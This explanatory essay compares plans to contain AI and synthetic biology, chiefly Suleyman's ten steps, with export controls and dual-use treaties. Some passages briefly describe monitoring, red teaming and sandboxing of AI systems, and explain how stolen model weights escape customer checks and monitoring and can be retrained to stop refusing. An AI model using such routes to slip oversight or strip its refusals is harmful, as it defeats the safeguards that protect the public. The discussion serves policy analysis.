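# Containment plans for AI and biotechnology compared with export controls and dual-use governance

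## What containment and dual-use governance mean

In debates about advanced technology, containment means keeping a technology's development, spread and use within limits that people set and can enforce. Several authors have proposed plans to contain artificial intelligence (AI) and synthetic biology (designing new organisms and redesigning existing ones). The best-known plan comes from Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and later became chief executive of Microsoft AI. *The Coming Wave*, which he wrote with the writer Michael Bhaskar, sets out ten steps, ranging from the level of code and DNA to international treaties (Suleyman and Bhaskar, 2023).

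Governments have regulated older sensitive technologies for more than half a century. They license exports of centrifuge parts and nerve agent ingredients, they have signed treaties against whole classes of weapons, and some review risky laboratory research before it starts. Much of this is called dual-use governance, because the technologies have ordinary uses as well as harmful ones. Comparing containment plans with these older systems can show which proposed measures already exist in law, which do not, and how well the existing ones have worked. Their past results matter because some proposals, such as export controls on AI chips, use an instrument with a long track record.

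### Containing a technology, a state or a single system

*From the Page* (Suleyman, 2025), a book excerpt, defines containment as a general power to control and restrict technologies, and to shut them down if necessary, whether people are still developing them or already using them. This sometimes includes stopping a technology from spreading in the first place. *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* (Suleyman, 2023), an article drawn from the same book, describes containment as an interlocking set of technical, social and legal mechanisms. The word therefore covers both an ability and the mechanisms meant to provide it. A government can have mechanisms such as an export law, a licensing office and a signed treaty and still lack the ability to control a technology.

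He mostly uses "containment" to mean guardrails that are strong enough, in theory, to stop a runaway catastrophe. He also warns against taking the word too literally, as a "magic box" that seals a technology away, though rogue malware or a dangerous pathogen might call for something that drastic.

Even so, his definition is demanding. Few existing systems give anyone the power to close a technology down, and most do not aim to. The rules on nuclear energy, for example, allow reactors to run under inspection. The broader definition in the opening sentence also covers systems that only limit a technology.

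In foreign policy, containment has an older meaning: limiting the influence of a rival state. On 22 February 1946 George Kennan, an American diplomat in Moscow, sent Washington a 5,000-word cable arguing that Soviet communism was inherently expansionist and that the United States should resist its attempts to gain influence. Shapiro (2023) opens *The Coming Wave by Mustafa Suleyman review* with this cable and notes that the strategy defined American foreign policy for the next forty years. Rojansky and Kimmage write in *George F. Kennan, Containment, and the West's Current Russia Problem* that Kennan himself meant a primarily non-military strategy, in which the West would recognise its adversary's vulnerabilities and show that it could solve pressing problems itself.

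In practice, the two meanings are not kept separate. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of certain chips used to train AI. The Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech*, a 2024 policy brief, attributes those restrictions to security concerns between the two countries rather than to any international agreement on the risks of AI. Such a rule might slow a rival considerably without limiting what American companies build, so it would be containment in Kennan's sense but hardly in Suleyman's.

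Engineers use "containment" more narrowly still, to mean restraining a single AI system. They may run a model on machines with no internet connection, restrict the tools it can operate, or check its output before it has any effect. Biologists use the word similarly, for the sealed cabinets and filtered air that keep a pathogen inside a laboratory. Such measures can work perfectly where they are used, but they don't stop a competitor from building the same system without them, so containing the technology also requires dealing with competitors.

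### What makes a technology dual-use

A technology is dual-use if it has both civilian and military uses or, in biology, if it can be used for both beneficial and seriously harmful purposes. The definition has two parts because people in these fields were concerned about different risks. *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* (Harris, 2016) compares the official definitions. European Union law defines dual-use items as those with both civil and military uses, and American export rules define them similarly. A 2004 report from the US National Academy of Sciences instead described the dilemma in biology as the potential for terrorists to misuse the same technologies that serve human betterment. Researchers at the University of Maryland also included well-intentioned research that accidentally causes harm.

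These wordings classify cases differently. An army laboratory developing a vaccine is a military user, but a biologist worried about misuse may see nothing wrong with it. The same biologist would worry about a lone civilian with a stolen pathogen, who is not a military user.

Nuclear specialists also use "dual-use" in a way that can confuse newcomers. James Acton, who wrote the nuclear chapter in Harris's volume, notes that export-control officials often reserve the term for goods with both nuclear and non-nuclear applications. His example is a type of pressure gauge that can monitor a uranium enrichment plant and does a similar job in other industries.

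Uranium enrichment is the standard nuclear example of dual use. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 per cent of the isotope uranium-235, and most power reactors need fuel with a higher share, which enrichment plants supply. Above 20 per cent, the material counts as highly enriched and can sustain the chain reaction of a bomb, though practical weapon designs call for at least 80 per cent. The same technology can therefore produce reactor fuel or material for a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly the amount from which someone might make a bomb.

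Acton also gives an example of how easily a dual-use question can be overlooked. In 2009 GE Hitachi, a nuclear engineering company, applied for a US licence to enrich uranium with lasers. The company had boasted that its plant would be smaller and use less energy than a centrifuge plant. A smaller plant would presumably be easier to hide, so it mattered whether commercial success would tempt other countries to copy the method. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission held that its non-proliferation role was limited to the handling of classified information and that the rest was up to the executive branch, which ignored the issue. GE Hitachi did produce an assessment, but it was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies. The commission granted the licence in September 2012.

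Dual use is older in chemistry. According to Suleyman, Alfred Nobel intended his explosives only for mining and railway construction, but armies used them in war. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, and German troops released it as a poison gas at Ypres in 1915.

DNA synthesis is a dual-use technology in biology. Medical researchers routinely use machines that make strands of DNA to a written specification, and the same machines could help someone build a pathogen.

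Examples from computing include software and AI chips. Acton mentions software that models reactor cores, which weapon designers might adapt for their own studies. Several American universities have announced that they hold between 100 and 300 of Nvidia's H100 chips for academic research, while AI companies link thousands of such chips to train their most capable models. The Centre for Future Generations therefore considers it an overreaction to treat every individual chip as dual-use. Its concern is how many chips someone accumulates and for what purpose.

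There is no settled view on whether AI models should be called dual-use. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, applied the term to powerful general-purpose models. The EU's AI Act does not use it. Part of the difficulty is that the term traditionally suggests one good use and one bad one, while a general-purpose model has an enormous number of both. Suleyman argues that a technology gets harder to contain as its uses multiply, and contrasts a nuclear weapon, which has one purpose, with a computer, which has countless purposes. That seems right, at least for regulators who work by naming particular items and uses.

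Harris's account of governance includes measures beyond legislation, at every level from the international to the individual scientist. These measures may aim to prevent hostile use, control access to materials and knowledge, or ensure that people with access handle them safely. Robert Rosner observes in a preface to the same volume that investigators can sometimes trace radioactive material to its origin, but that tracing a biological attack is far harder and tracing a computer attack may be practically impossible. Rules that depend on catching violators are therefore weaker in biology and computing.

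### The existing regimes

Dual-use governance relies mainly on seven international arrangements. Three are treaties, which legally bind their parties. The other four are groups of supplier countries that agree on common export guidelines, which each member applies through its own legislation. The guidelines are voluntary for governments, but a company that breaks the resulting national law can face prosecution.

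| Regime | Began | Subject | Members | Legally binding? | Inspections? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | In force 1970 | Spread of nuclear weapons, disarmament, peaceful nuclear energy | About 190 states | Yes | Yes, by the IAEA, in states without nuclear weapons |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Exports of nuclear goods and technology, and of related dual-use items | 48 governments | No | No |
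| Australia Group | 1985 | Exports that could help make chemical or biological weapons | 42 countries and the EU | No | No |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Exports of missiles, drones and their components | 35 countries, after India joined in 2016 | No | No |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Exports of conventional arms and dual-use goods | 42 states | No | No |
| Biological Weapons Convention | In force 1975 | Ban on biological and toxin weapons | Nearly 190 states | Yes | No |
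| Chemical Weapons Convention | In force 1997 | Ban on chemical weapons, destruction of stockpiles | 193 states | Yes | Yes, by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons |

The treaties and the clubs depend on each other, as the nuclear case shows. Under Article III.2 of the NPT, a party may not supply a state without nuclear weapons with nuclear material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing it, unless the material is under safeguards, meaning IAEA checks (text reproduced in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). The article does not list this equipment. Fifteen states met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, and the committee that grew out of those meetings still interprets the phrase.

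The Nuclear Suppliers Group formed in 1975, a year after India tested a nuclear device. It keeps one list of specifically nuclear items and another of dual-use items. In a presentation to the NPT review conference in May, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) said that safeguards verify that nobody has diverted declared nuclear material, while export controls prevent materials and equipment from reaching weapons programmes.

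The Australia Group also began after a failure, Iraq's use of chemical weapons in its war with Iran. Australia convened the first meeting in 1985, and membership has since grown from 15 countries to 42 plus the EU (Wong (2025), in *40th Anniversary of the Australia Group*). Members coordinate their controls, but each keeps sovereign control over its own licensing and enforcement, according to the chair's statement of the Australia Group (2026).

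Wassenaar covers the widest range of goods, from conventional weapons to lasers and imaging sensors. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) names its 42 participants, among them the United States, Russia and Ukraine. China is not on the list, an awkward absence if the arrangement is ever to carry rules on AI hardware. (Some accounts date the arrangement to 1995. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Wassenaar Arrangement* counts from a declaration in The Hague that December, whereas the members adopted its founding document in July 1996.)

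Rosner calls it remarkable that the NPT has had so few major violations, but concedes in the same preface that sanctions failed to curb North Korea's nuclear ambitions. The small number of violations is encouraging, but the treaty can't be the only reason for it. Harris notes that military deterrence and defence helped persuade at least some countries that they did not need a bomb, and there is much less of that kind of help in biology and computing.

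### How chips become weights, and text becomes DNA

Plans for AI and biotechnology aim at particular points in two production processes, so it helps to know roughly how each one runs.

A current AI model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which a program combines with an input to compute an output. The weights start out random. During training, the developer runs text through the model, which predicts the next word. An algorithm then measures the error, calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have reduced it, and makes those small changes. After trillions of words, the predictions are very good, and the weights reflect a great deal about grammar, chemistry or programming that nobody wrote into them by hand. Developers usually then train the model further on narrower material, such as worked problems or examples of helpful answers.

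This arithmetic takes compute, the processing power of specialised chips. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the work is usually done by thousands of chips, joined by special networking equipment, in large data centres that use a lot of electricity. A developer can own the data centre or rent time in someone else's. The other ingredients are data and algorithms. People can copy and send these, and the finished weights, with almost no effort, while chips are physical objects and much easier to trace. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it, on far fewer chips than the training required. A model whose weights anyone can download from the developer is called an open-weight model.

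DNA is a chain of four chemical units, which biologists write as the letters A, C, G and T. Researchers can therefore store a gene in a text file, and public databases hold the sequences of many organisms, including some dangerous ones. A researcher who needs a gene usually orders it from a supplier instead of extracting it from a living thing. She submits the sequence, and the supplier builds short strands one letter at a time, joins them into the full sequence, checks the result and mails her a small tube of DNA. Laboratories can also buy a machine and make the DNA themselves. Suleyman and Bhaskar say such a machine costs a few tens of thousands of dollars and fits on a garage workbench. Turning the DNA into a virus takes further skill and equipment.

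In both processes the information travels freely, but the physical step needs a machine, and often a company that owns one. Export controls developed around physical goods because weapon-making historically depended on them. The Wassenaar lists and the EU's export regulation also cover some software, but both exempt software that is "generally available to the public". The Centre for Future Generations asks how such rules would classify a general-purpose AI model. On a plain reading, the exemption could cover any model if its developer has posted the weights for download.

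## Why containment is thought necessary, and why plans come in steps

*The Coming Wave* begins with a chapter titled "Containment Is Not Possible", and its final part begins with one titled "Containment Must Be Possible". Suleyman and Bhaskar write that almost every foundational technology in history became cheaper and easier to use and then spread widely. They expect AI and synthetic biology to do the same, because rival states want them, companies can earn enormous sums from them, and scientists publish openly.

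Four features are supposed to make these technologies harder to contain than earlier ones. Asymmetry means that a few people can have effects that once took an army. In the book's example, as the study-guide publisher SuperSummary retells it, a group of Ukrainian programmers, drone hobbyists and soldiers fixed small explosives to drones shortly after the Russian invasion of February 2022, hit vehicles and a supply base, and caused a Russian retreat. Hyper-evolution means the technology improves so fast that rules soon go out of date. Omni-use means it has uses almost everywhere, as electricity does. Autonomy means systems increasingly act without a person directing each step. Falling costs magnify all four features, according to a 2025 review from NDU Press.

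A large AI model plausibly has all four features. A DNA synthesiser fits less well. It has many uses and could do great damage in the wrong hands, but it does nothing by itself, although a virus made with its help would copy itself.

Suleyman doesn't think that stopping technological development is a safe alternative. He argues that societies that stagnate technologically tend to collapse, and that a government that tried to prevent every catastrophe might end up watching everyone all the time. He wants a narrow path between catastrophe and a surveillance state. When he says containment "must be possible", he is expressing a need, and he admits that nobody yet has the answers. The historical record is better evidence of whether containment can be achieved than the need for it.

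### Has technology always spread?

The premise that foundational technologies spread is partly true by selection, since people call a technology foundational because it spread and mostly forget the ones that didn't. Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs write in *AI's Wave* (Issues in Science and Technology) that professional historians would find the picture of successive waves simplistic.

In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg reviews a long series of attempts to hold a technology back, many of which failed. Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because of lobbying by the dairy industry. American export controls on encryption failed in the 1990s because code is so easy to copy. In 1996 Congress barred federal funding for research that destroys human embryos, but private funders and individual states paid for the work instead. Drug production and use remain widespread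 after decades of enforcement, which has drastically reduced scientific research on the same drugs.

Other attempts at restraint did better. A protocol against blinding laser weapons, which the United Nations issued in 1995, came into force in 1998, before any army had used such a weapon in battle. The Red Cross called it the first such ban since 1868, when governments outlawed exploding bullets. Most countries banned human reproductive cloning after the birth of Dolly the sheep, and the bans have held, probably because hardly anyone wants the technology. A 2006 US law kept an American online gambling market from growing by stopping banks and card companies from processing the payments, though it left online gambling legal. Two favourite examples of restraint, the Ottoman ban on printing and the Chinese bans on overseas trade, are doubtful. Sandberg finds little evidence that the Ottoman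 ban was comprehensive, and the Chinese policy kept changing.

Although all of the bans had gaps, he concludes from these cases that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when one body decides and enforces. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in small, hidden places, when the incentives to do so are strong, and when many parties have a say.

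On this pattern, nuclear weapons were a favourable case for containment, since nobody can enrich uranium at home. Even so, Sandberg thinks political pressure did more than legal restrictions. AI is a mixed case, because a government can find the data centres that train leading models, but the finished weights are about as portable as the encryption code was. The incentives are strong at both stages. The record shows that technology does not always spread, but it gives little reason to think that technologies that are both easy to copy and in high demand can be contained.

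### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Suleyman's argument relies on the idea that some technologies are too dangerous to let spread at all. Nick Bostrom developed the most careful version of that idea in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

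His main illustration is an imagined history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Later work showed that a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In the imagined history, a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass are enough. Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. A ban on nuclear physics would have led the banned physicists to guess at the reason for it. Sooner or later someone would have used the method, and governments would have started confiscating window glass.

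The hypothesis itself is more exact. If technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three parts:

- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to break the law.
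- No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, particularly where vital security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false. It would be hard to refute because it sets no date, and a long run of harmless inventions would not rule out a catastrophic one later.

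It also goes further than most containment plans. He thinks general protection against a technology that lets individuals kill millions would require real-time surveillance of the whole world. He also lists partial measures for biology that are much closer to what the plans contain, such as background checks on some laboratory staff, licences for amateur biologists, and a small number of closely monitored companies that make DNA to order in place of machines that anyone can buy.

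### How much AI helps a novice in the laboratory

Of Bostrom's four types of vulnerability, the easy-nukes type matters most for biology. It depends on how much damage one incident does and how easily someone can cause it. Suleyman recalls a professor saying at a seminar that a single person probably already had the capacity to kill a billion people. If AI supplied the missing expertise, many more people might have that capacity.

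Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested part of this premise in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants came in for 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

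The tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed all three of the following: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a type of virus that researchers use in gene therapy. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) did so, a difference that chance could easily produce.

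The AI group did better on some other measures. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the other group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks after the fact, the researchers estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

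In the chat logs, models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often produced wrong sequences and reagents for the DNA assembly, and novices may not have known enough to notice the errors. This may partly explain why the help was limited. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

This is decent evidence against a large effect on novices from those models, and weak evidence against a moderate one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, but so few people in either group succeeded that the study had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and nobody had to carry a project from start to finish. However, more than half of the internet group learned to keep human cells alive without a teacher, which the researchers had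 expected to be much harder.

People with some training differ from novices because they can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. The models have also changed. GPT-5 was released on 7 August 2025, only two weeks before the trial ended. OpenAI's o3, which was available from the start of the trial, scores 147 on the capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, while GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, scores 159. We can't infer from these scores how a novice would do with the newer model, because benchmark scores predicted laboratory results poorly in the trial.

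### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Sandberg takes from Bostrom the technology completion conjecture, which holds that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability. Even if this is right, it doesn't determine which capability comes first, and people may still be able to influence when a dangerous technology arrives.

Differential technology development is the proposal to use this freedom to speed up technologies that reduce risk and slow down those that increase it. Sandberg credits Bostrom with first articulating it. A helpful technology might defend against a risky one, replace it, or make it safer, as carbon capture does for a coal plant. Sandberg's best example is hypothetical. If people had invented vaccines before long sea voyages began, and nothing obvious prevented them, the peoples of the Americas might have escaped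 the epidemics that European ships brought.

He puts more weight on speeding up protective technologies than on holding back dangerous ones, because bans often fail. This is hard because people rarely know enough about a technology while it is still easy to steer, and by the time they understand it, strong interests have formed around it. Choosing which technologies to develop first also requires predicting which ones will turn out to be defensive.

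### What a delay buys

The same reasoning gives the first argument for planning in steps. Suleyman writes that "buying time in an era of hyperevolution is invaluable", but the time is valuable only if someone uses it, as a simple calculation shows.

A developer loses control of a dangerous capability, at the latest, when an open-weight model matches it. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

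Suppose that in month 0 a closed model becomes able to find serious flaws in widely used software, and that software makers need ten months to find and fix those flaws. The ten months, like the delays in the table, are illustrative. The number of months without protection is the time the defence takes, minus the lag and any extra delay from controls, with a minimum of zero.

| Extra delay from controls | Open-weight models catch up | Defence ready | Months without protection |
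|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 4 | Month 10 | 6 |
| 3 months | Month 7 | Month 10 | 3 |
| 6 months | Month 10 | Month 10 | 0 |
| 12 months | Month 16 | Month 10 | 0 |

Only the first six months of a year's delay are useful. If the defence had needed only three months, no delay would have been necessary. If no defence is possible, a delay only postpones the harm.

How much a partial delay helps depends on the kind of harm. Ordinary online fraud does damage every week, so three unprotected months do about half as much damage as six. Someone planning a single catastrophic attack may need only one unprotected week, so a delay helps against them only if the defence is ready before the capability spreads.

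Controls can also slow defenders. If a rule delays open-weight models by three months but also delays security researchers' work by four months because they can't use the closed model, the world is exposed for an extra month.

The lag is uncertain. Epoch AI earlier estimated it at three months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a lag of six to seven months as of October 2026, which would cut the unprotected period in the first row to between three and four months.

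These lag figures measure how long ago closed models passed the level that open models have now reached. They don't show how long open developers will take to reach today's frontier. For example, yaroslavvb (2026) used a different index in *How far behind is open-source AI?* and calculated that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51, while the best closed model at the time scored 60.

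Even the longest of these estimates is short compared with the time it takes to negotiate a treaty. This is one reason to start with quick measures and rely on them while slower ones are developed. The biologist Kevin Esvelt's plan against pandemics, "Delay, Detect, Defend", is named after its steps, in order.

### What several barriers buy

The second argument for a plan with many parts is that no single measure is reliable. Suleyman and Bhaskar describe their steps as a "hard, nested set of constraints", in which a person who gets past one still faces the next.

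If each of four barriers fails to stop 20 per cent of attempts, and the failures are independent, the chance that an attempt gets past all four is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016, or one in 625.

Real failures often share a cause. As an illustration, suppose that each of four barriers fails in 20 per cent of attempts overall, and that in 5 per cent of attempts something defeats all four at once. If the barriers fail independently in the remaining attempts, each fails in about 15.8 per cent of them. The chance of getting past all four is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158⁴, or about 5.1 per cent.

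| Number of barriers | All fail, independent failures | All fail, with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.0% |

When four barriers can fail from a shared cause, they let through about 32 times as many attempts as they would if they failed independently, and adding a fifth barrier hardly changes the number. It would be better to work on the shared cause.

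Several safeguards can fail for the same reason. A company that runs its own AI model can check who its customers are, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and watch for suspicious use. Someone who steals the model's weights avoids the customer checks and the monitoring immediately, and can then retrain the model to stop refusing. Similarly, a laboratory with its own DNA synthesiser bypasses every check that depends on a supplier seeing the order.

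The number of attempts also matters. If each attempt has a 1 in 625 chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have about a 15 per cent chance of at least one success. That may be acceptable for fraud, but it would not be for a pandemic.

The two arguments support somewhat different designs. The need to buy time favours a sequence that starts with quick measures, while layering favours several measures in force together, chosen so that they are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

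### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject much of this approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare restrictions on who may have powerful AI to nuclear non-proliferation, and think the policy is brittle because it works only while every capable developer complies, and building a given capability keeps getting cheaper. One leak or one defiant developer can undo it, and a society that relied on it will have neglected its other defences. They argue that restriction also leaves a few companies in control of the technology, which is itself dangerous, and makes everyone depend on the same few systems.

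They would rather build resilience, meaning the capacity to prevent, absorb and recover from harm no matter who has the technology. When a model writes a persuasive e-mail, it has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster. An e-mail filter that catches fraud works whichever model wrote the message.

The evidence above supports much of this. A lag of a few months is a weak basis for permanent restriction, and Sandberg's failed bans mostly involved things that people could make or copy cheaply. Some advocates of containment share the worry about concentrated power. Suleyman names mass surveillance as one of the two outcomes to avoid, and Bostrom's general remedy would require it.

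Bostrom's paper, though older, contains the main reply, which is that resilience works only if a society can withstand the first disaster and learn from it. For some technologies the first disaster may be too large, and an affordable defence may never exist, as he thinks may be true of nuclear weapons. A second reply follows from the delay calculation. Where a defence is possible but slow to build, a temporary restriction can give society time to build it. On that view, restriction and resilience complement each other, and the restriction needs an end date or at least a purpose.

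The remaining dispute is mostly over empirical questions of how much harm a first success could do and how long the defence would take compared with the lag. Once software makers have a fix, they can send it to millions of machines in a day. A new vaccine has to go through trials, be manufactured and then be given to people one at a time, so the case for restricting access is stronger for dangerous biology than for most of what AI models do.

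## Suleyman's ten steps toward containment

Suleyman and Bhaskar set out their ten-step plan in the last chapter of *The Coming Wave* and picture the steps as concentric circles. The innermost circle holds the relatively few people who develop AI and synthetic biology, and the circles widen from there to companies, governments and the general public.

| Step | Who acts | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical safety | Researchers and engineers | Reduce possible harms and keep people in control |
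| 2. Audits | Developers and outside testers | Make technology transparent and its developers accountable |
| 3. Choke points | Governments and dominant suppliers | Slow development, so that regulators and defences can catch up |
| 4. Makers | Developers, and critics who join them | Build controls into technology from the start |
| 5. Businesses | Founders, owners and boards | Bring companies' incentives into line with containment |
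| 6. Government | National governments | Enable states to build technology, regulate it and soften its effects |
| 7. Alliances | Governments acting together | Harmonise laws and programmes across borders |
| 8. Culture | Everyone who works on these technologies | Spread the lessons of failures quickly |
| 9. Movements | The public | Put pressure on all the others |
| 10. Coherence | Everyone | Make the measures reinforce one another |

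### Developers and companies

The plan begins with an Apollo-scale research programme on AI safety and biosafety. Suleyman and Bhaskar say that tens of thousands of people build advanced AI, while only a few hundred work on making it safe. They want more funding and a law requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their research budgets on safety. Developers would also have to test advanced systems rigorously before release and build in an off switch. Suleyman and Bhaskar think safety work is effective because it has already helped. Early language models often produced racist text, and engineers reduced but did not eliminate the problem by training the models on human feedback.

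A rule requiring companies to devote a share of their resources to safety research would need a definition of safety research. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could probably meet part of the requirement by relabelling work it already does.

Audits check whether safety measures work. In red teaming, testers attack a system under controlled conditions to find its weaknesses. In scalable supervision, developers use automated tools, including other AI systems, to check more output than people could read. Suleyman also hopes for mathematical proofs that an algorithm cannot cause certain harms. Such proofs exist for some small programs, but they are much harder for a large model, whose behaviour depends on billions of weights. Most of these methods require access to the system, which a company can refuse unless the law gives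 auditors a right to it.

The book's choke points include Nvidia, which designs the leading AI chips; TSMC, which manufactures them; and ASML, which builds machines that TSMC needs. It also lists six companies that dominate cloud computing, a small group of leading AI developers, the limited number of experts, and supplies of rare earth elements. The developers look like a weaker choke point than they did in 2023, because open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by only a few months.

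All of these examples come from computing and its supply chain. The nearest biological equivalent would be the companies that make DNA to order, which Bostrom suggested monitoring closely.

The step on makers puts the burden of proof on developers to show that their technology is safe and effective. It also asks opponents to help build the technology. Mitcham and Fuchs, writing in Issues in Science and Technology, quote Suleyman as saying that "credible critics must become practitioners". He thinks that people who only write oversight frameworks and newspaper articles overestimate their influence. Someone who has trained a model knows better which safeguards are practical. But a critic employed by a company loses some independence, so outside auditors would still be necessary.

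For businesses, Suleyman proposes hybrid companies whose legal structure ties profit to a social purpose. He offers his own experience as a model, recalling that he stressed ethics and safety alongside profit when he co-founded DeepMind. Google later bought DeepMind, and a founder's intentions offer no protection after a sale unless the company's legal structure also binds the new owner.

### Governments and the public

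In the book, Suleyman and Bhaskar ask more of governments than of anyone else. They want governments to build technology themselves, hire people who understand it, set standards and keep a public record of the harms it causes. They also want governments to license advanced systems, with requirements that range from a few demands on developers of weak models to prior permission for very capable ones.

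Governments would also shift taxation from labour towards capital, partly through a tax on automation. If software replaces a worker, the government loses the income tax on her wages, but it can make up for this by taxing the company's extra profit or the automation itself. The new revenue would pay for security, welfare and a large retraining programme.

Such a tax might slow automation a little, but it would not stop anyone from building a dangerous system. It belongs in the plan because containment needs a functioning state to enforce it. Suleyman wrote in 2023 that the democratic nation-state is critical to managing these technologies and that the same technologies threaten it.

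Internationally, the book calls for this generation's equivalent of the nuclear treaty and for a new AI Audit Authority, which would monitor developments against objective criteria and avoid intervening too much. As described, the authority resembles the IAEA's inspectors more than a body that could order a company to stop. It would not cover biology, which would remain under a weapons convention that has no inspections.

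The last three steps contain fewer concrete measures. The authors want laboratories and companies to report their failures to each other, though this can conflict with security, because a detailed account of how a safeguard failed may also teach attackers. They want engineers to replace their "just-go-for-it" attitude with a more cautious one. They also want popular movements to press everyone else to act, because they think that neither technologists nor governments can manage alone and that past social changes often came from deliberate campaigns.

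Coherence means that the other nine steps have to fit together. A licence, for instance, is useful only if auditors have tests for it, and the tests have to come from safety research. That research takes time, which choke points might provide. If a country adopts strict licensing without allies, its developers might move abroad.

### An order of actors, not of dates

The steps are numbered outward from the laboratory, and *The Coming Wave* calls for pursuing all ten together because none is sufficient alone. The book also describes containment as work without an end, saying "The narrow path must be walked forever from here on out". The plan differs in this respect from Esvelt's sequence against pandemics, on which Suleyman draws.

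This makes the plan easy to start, since a company can begin red teaming without waiting for a treaty. But it gives a government with a small budget little help in deciding what to do first or what to do if a step fails. Some sequence will emerge anyway because the measures take such different amounts of time. The slowest, treaties and changes of culture, are in the outer circles.

### The objections of Mitcham and Fuchs

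In the same review, Mitcham and Fuchs find something "deeply naive and unrealistic" about many of the proposals. Their main example is the proposed Apollo programme for AI safety. They borrow the economist Richard Nelson's contrast between putting a man on the Moon and raising people out of poverty. The Moon landing was daunting, but everyone could recognise success. Poverty is a wicked problem, because people disagree about its causes and about what would count as a solution. Mitcham and Fuchs think an international AI safety programme would face a wicked problem too, even with enough money.

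They are right about the programme as a whole. Nobody will be able to declare AI safe and end the work, and a measure that works on one model may fail on the next. However, parts of the work are ordinary engineering with a clear test, such as whether a model still explains how to make a nerve agent after its safety training. More money and staff would probably help with those parts, but they would do much less to settle which countries may build which systems.

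Mitcham and Fuchs also object that Suleyman keeps writing about what "we" must do, when "we" can mean the two co-authors, AI researchers, engineers in general, the West or all of humanity. They doubt that the European Union or the United States could serve as a model for the whole world, or that any existing or conceivable body could detect and prevent dangerous AI development everywhere. They also suspect Suleyman of "pessimism aversion", his own term for the habit of looking away from bad news.

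Suleyman anticipates part of this. He admits that there is "no functional 'we'" and that appeals to one are meaningless at present, and he proposes to build one through the popular movements of the ninth step. The outer half of the plan therefore depends on something that doesn't exist yet.

In the summer of 2024, Mitcham and Fuchs granted that European and American moves to regulate AI could be read as attempts at the steps on government and alliances. The American effort has since weakened. President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI, and according to 72news.ru's *Директор Microsoft Сулейман призвал остановить разработку неуправляемого ИИ* (2026), he has repeatedly opposed regulation that might stifle the industry.

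### From containing a technology to containing a system

In his 2023 article, Suleyman wrote that the key to containment seemed to be "deft regulation on national and supranational levels". Two years later he was leading a new Microsoft team that aims to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human performance. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) asked how anyone could contain ("secure and control") a system designed to keep getting smarter than people.

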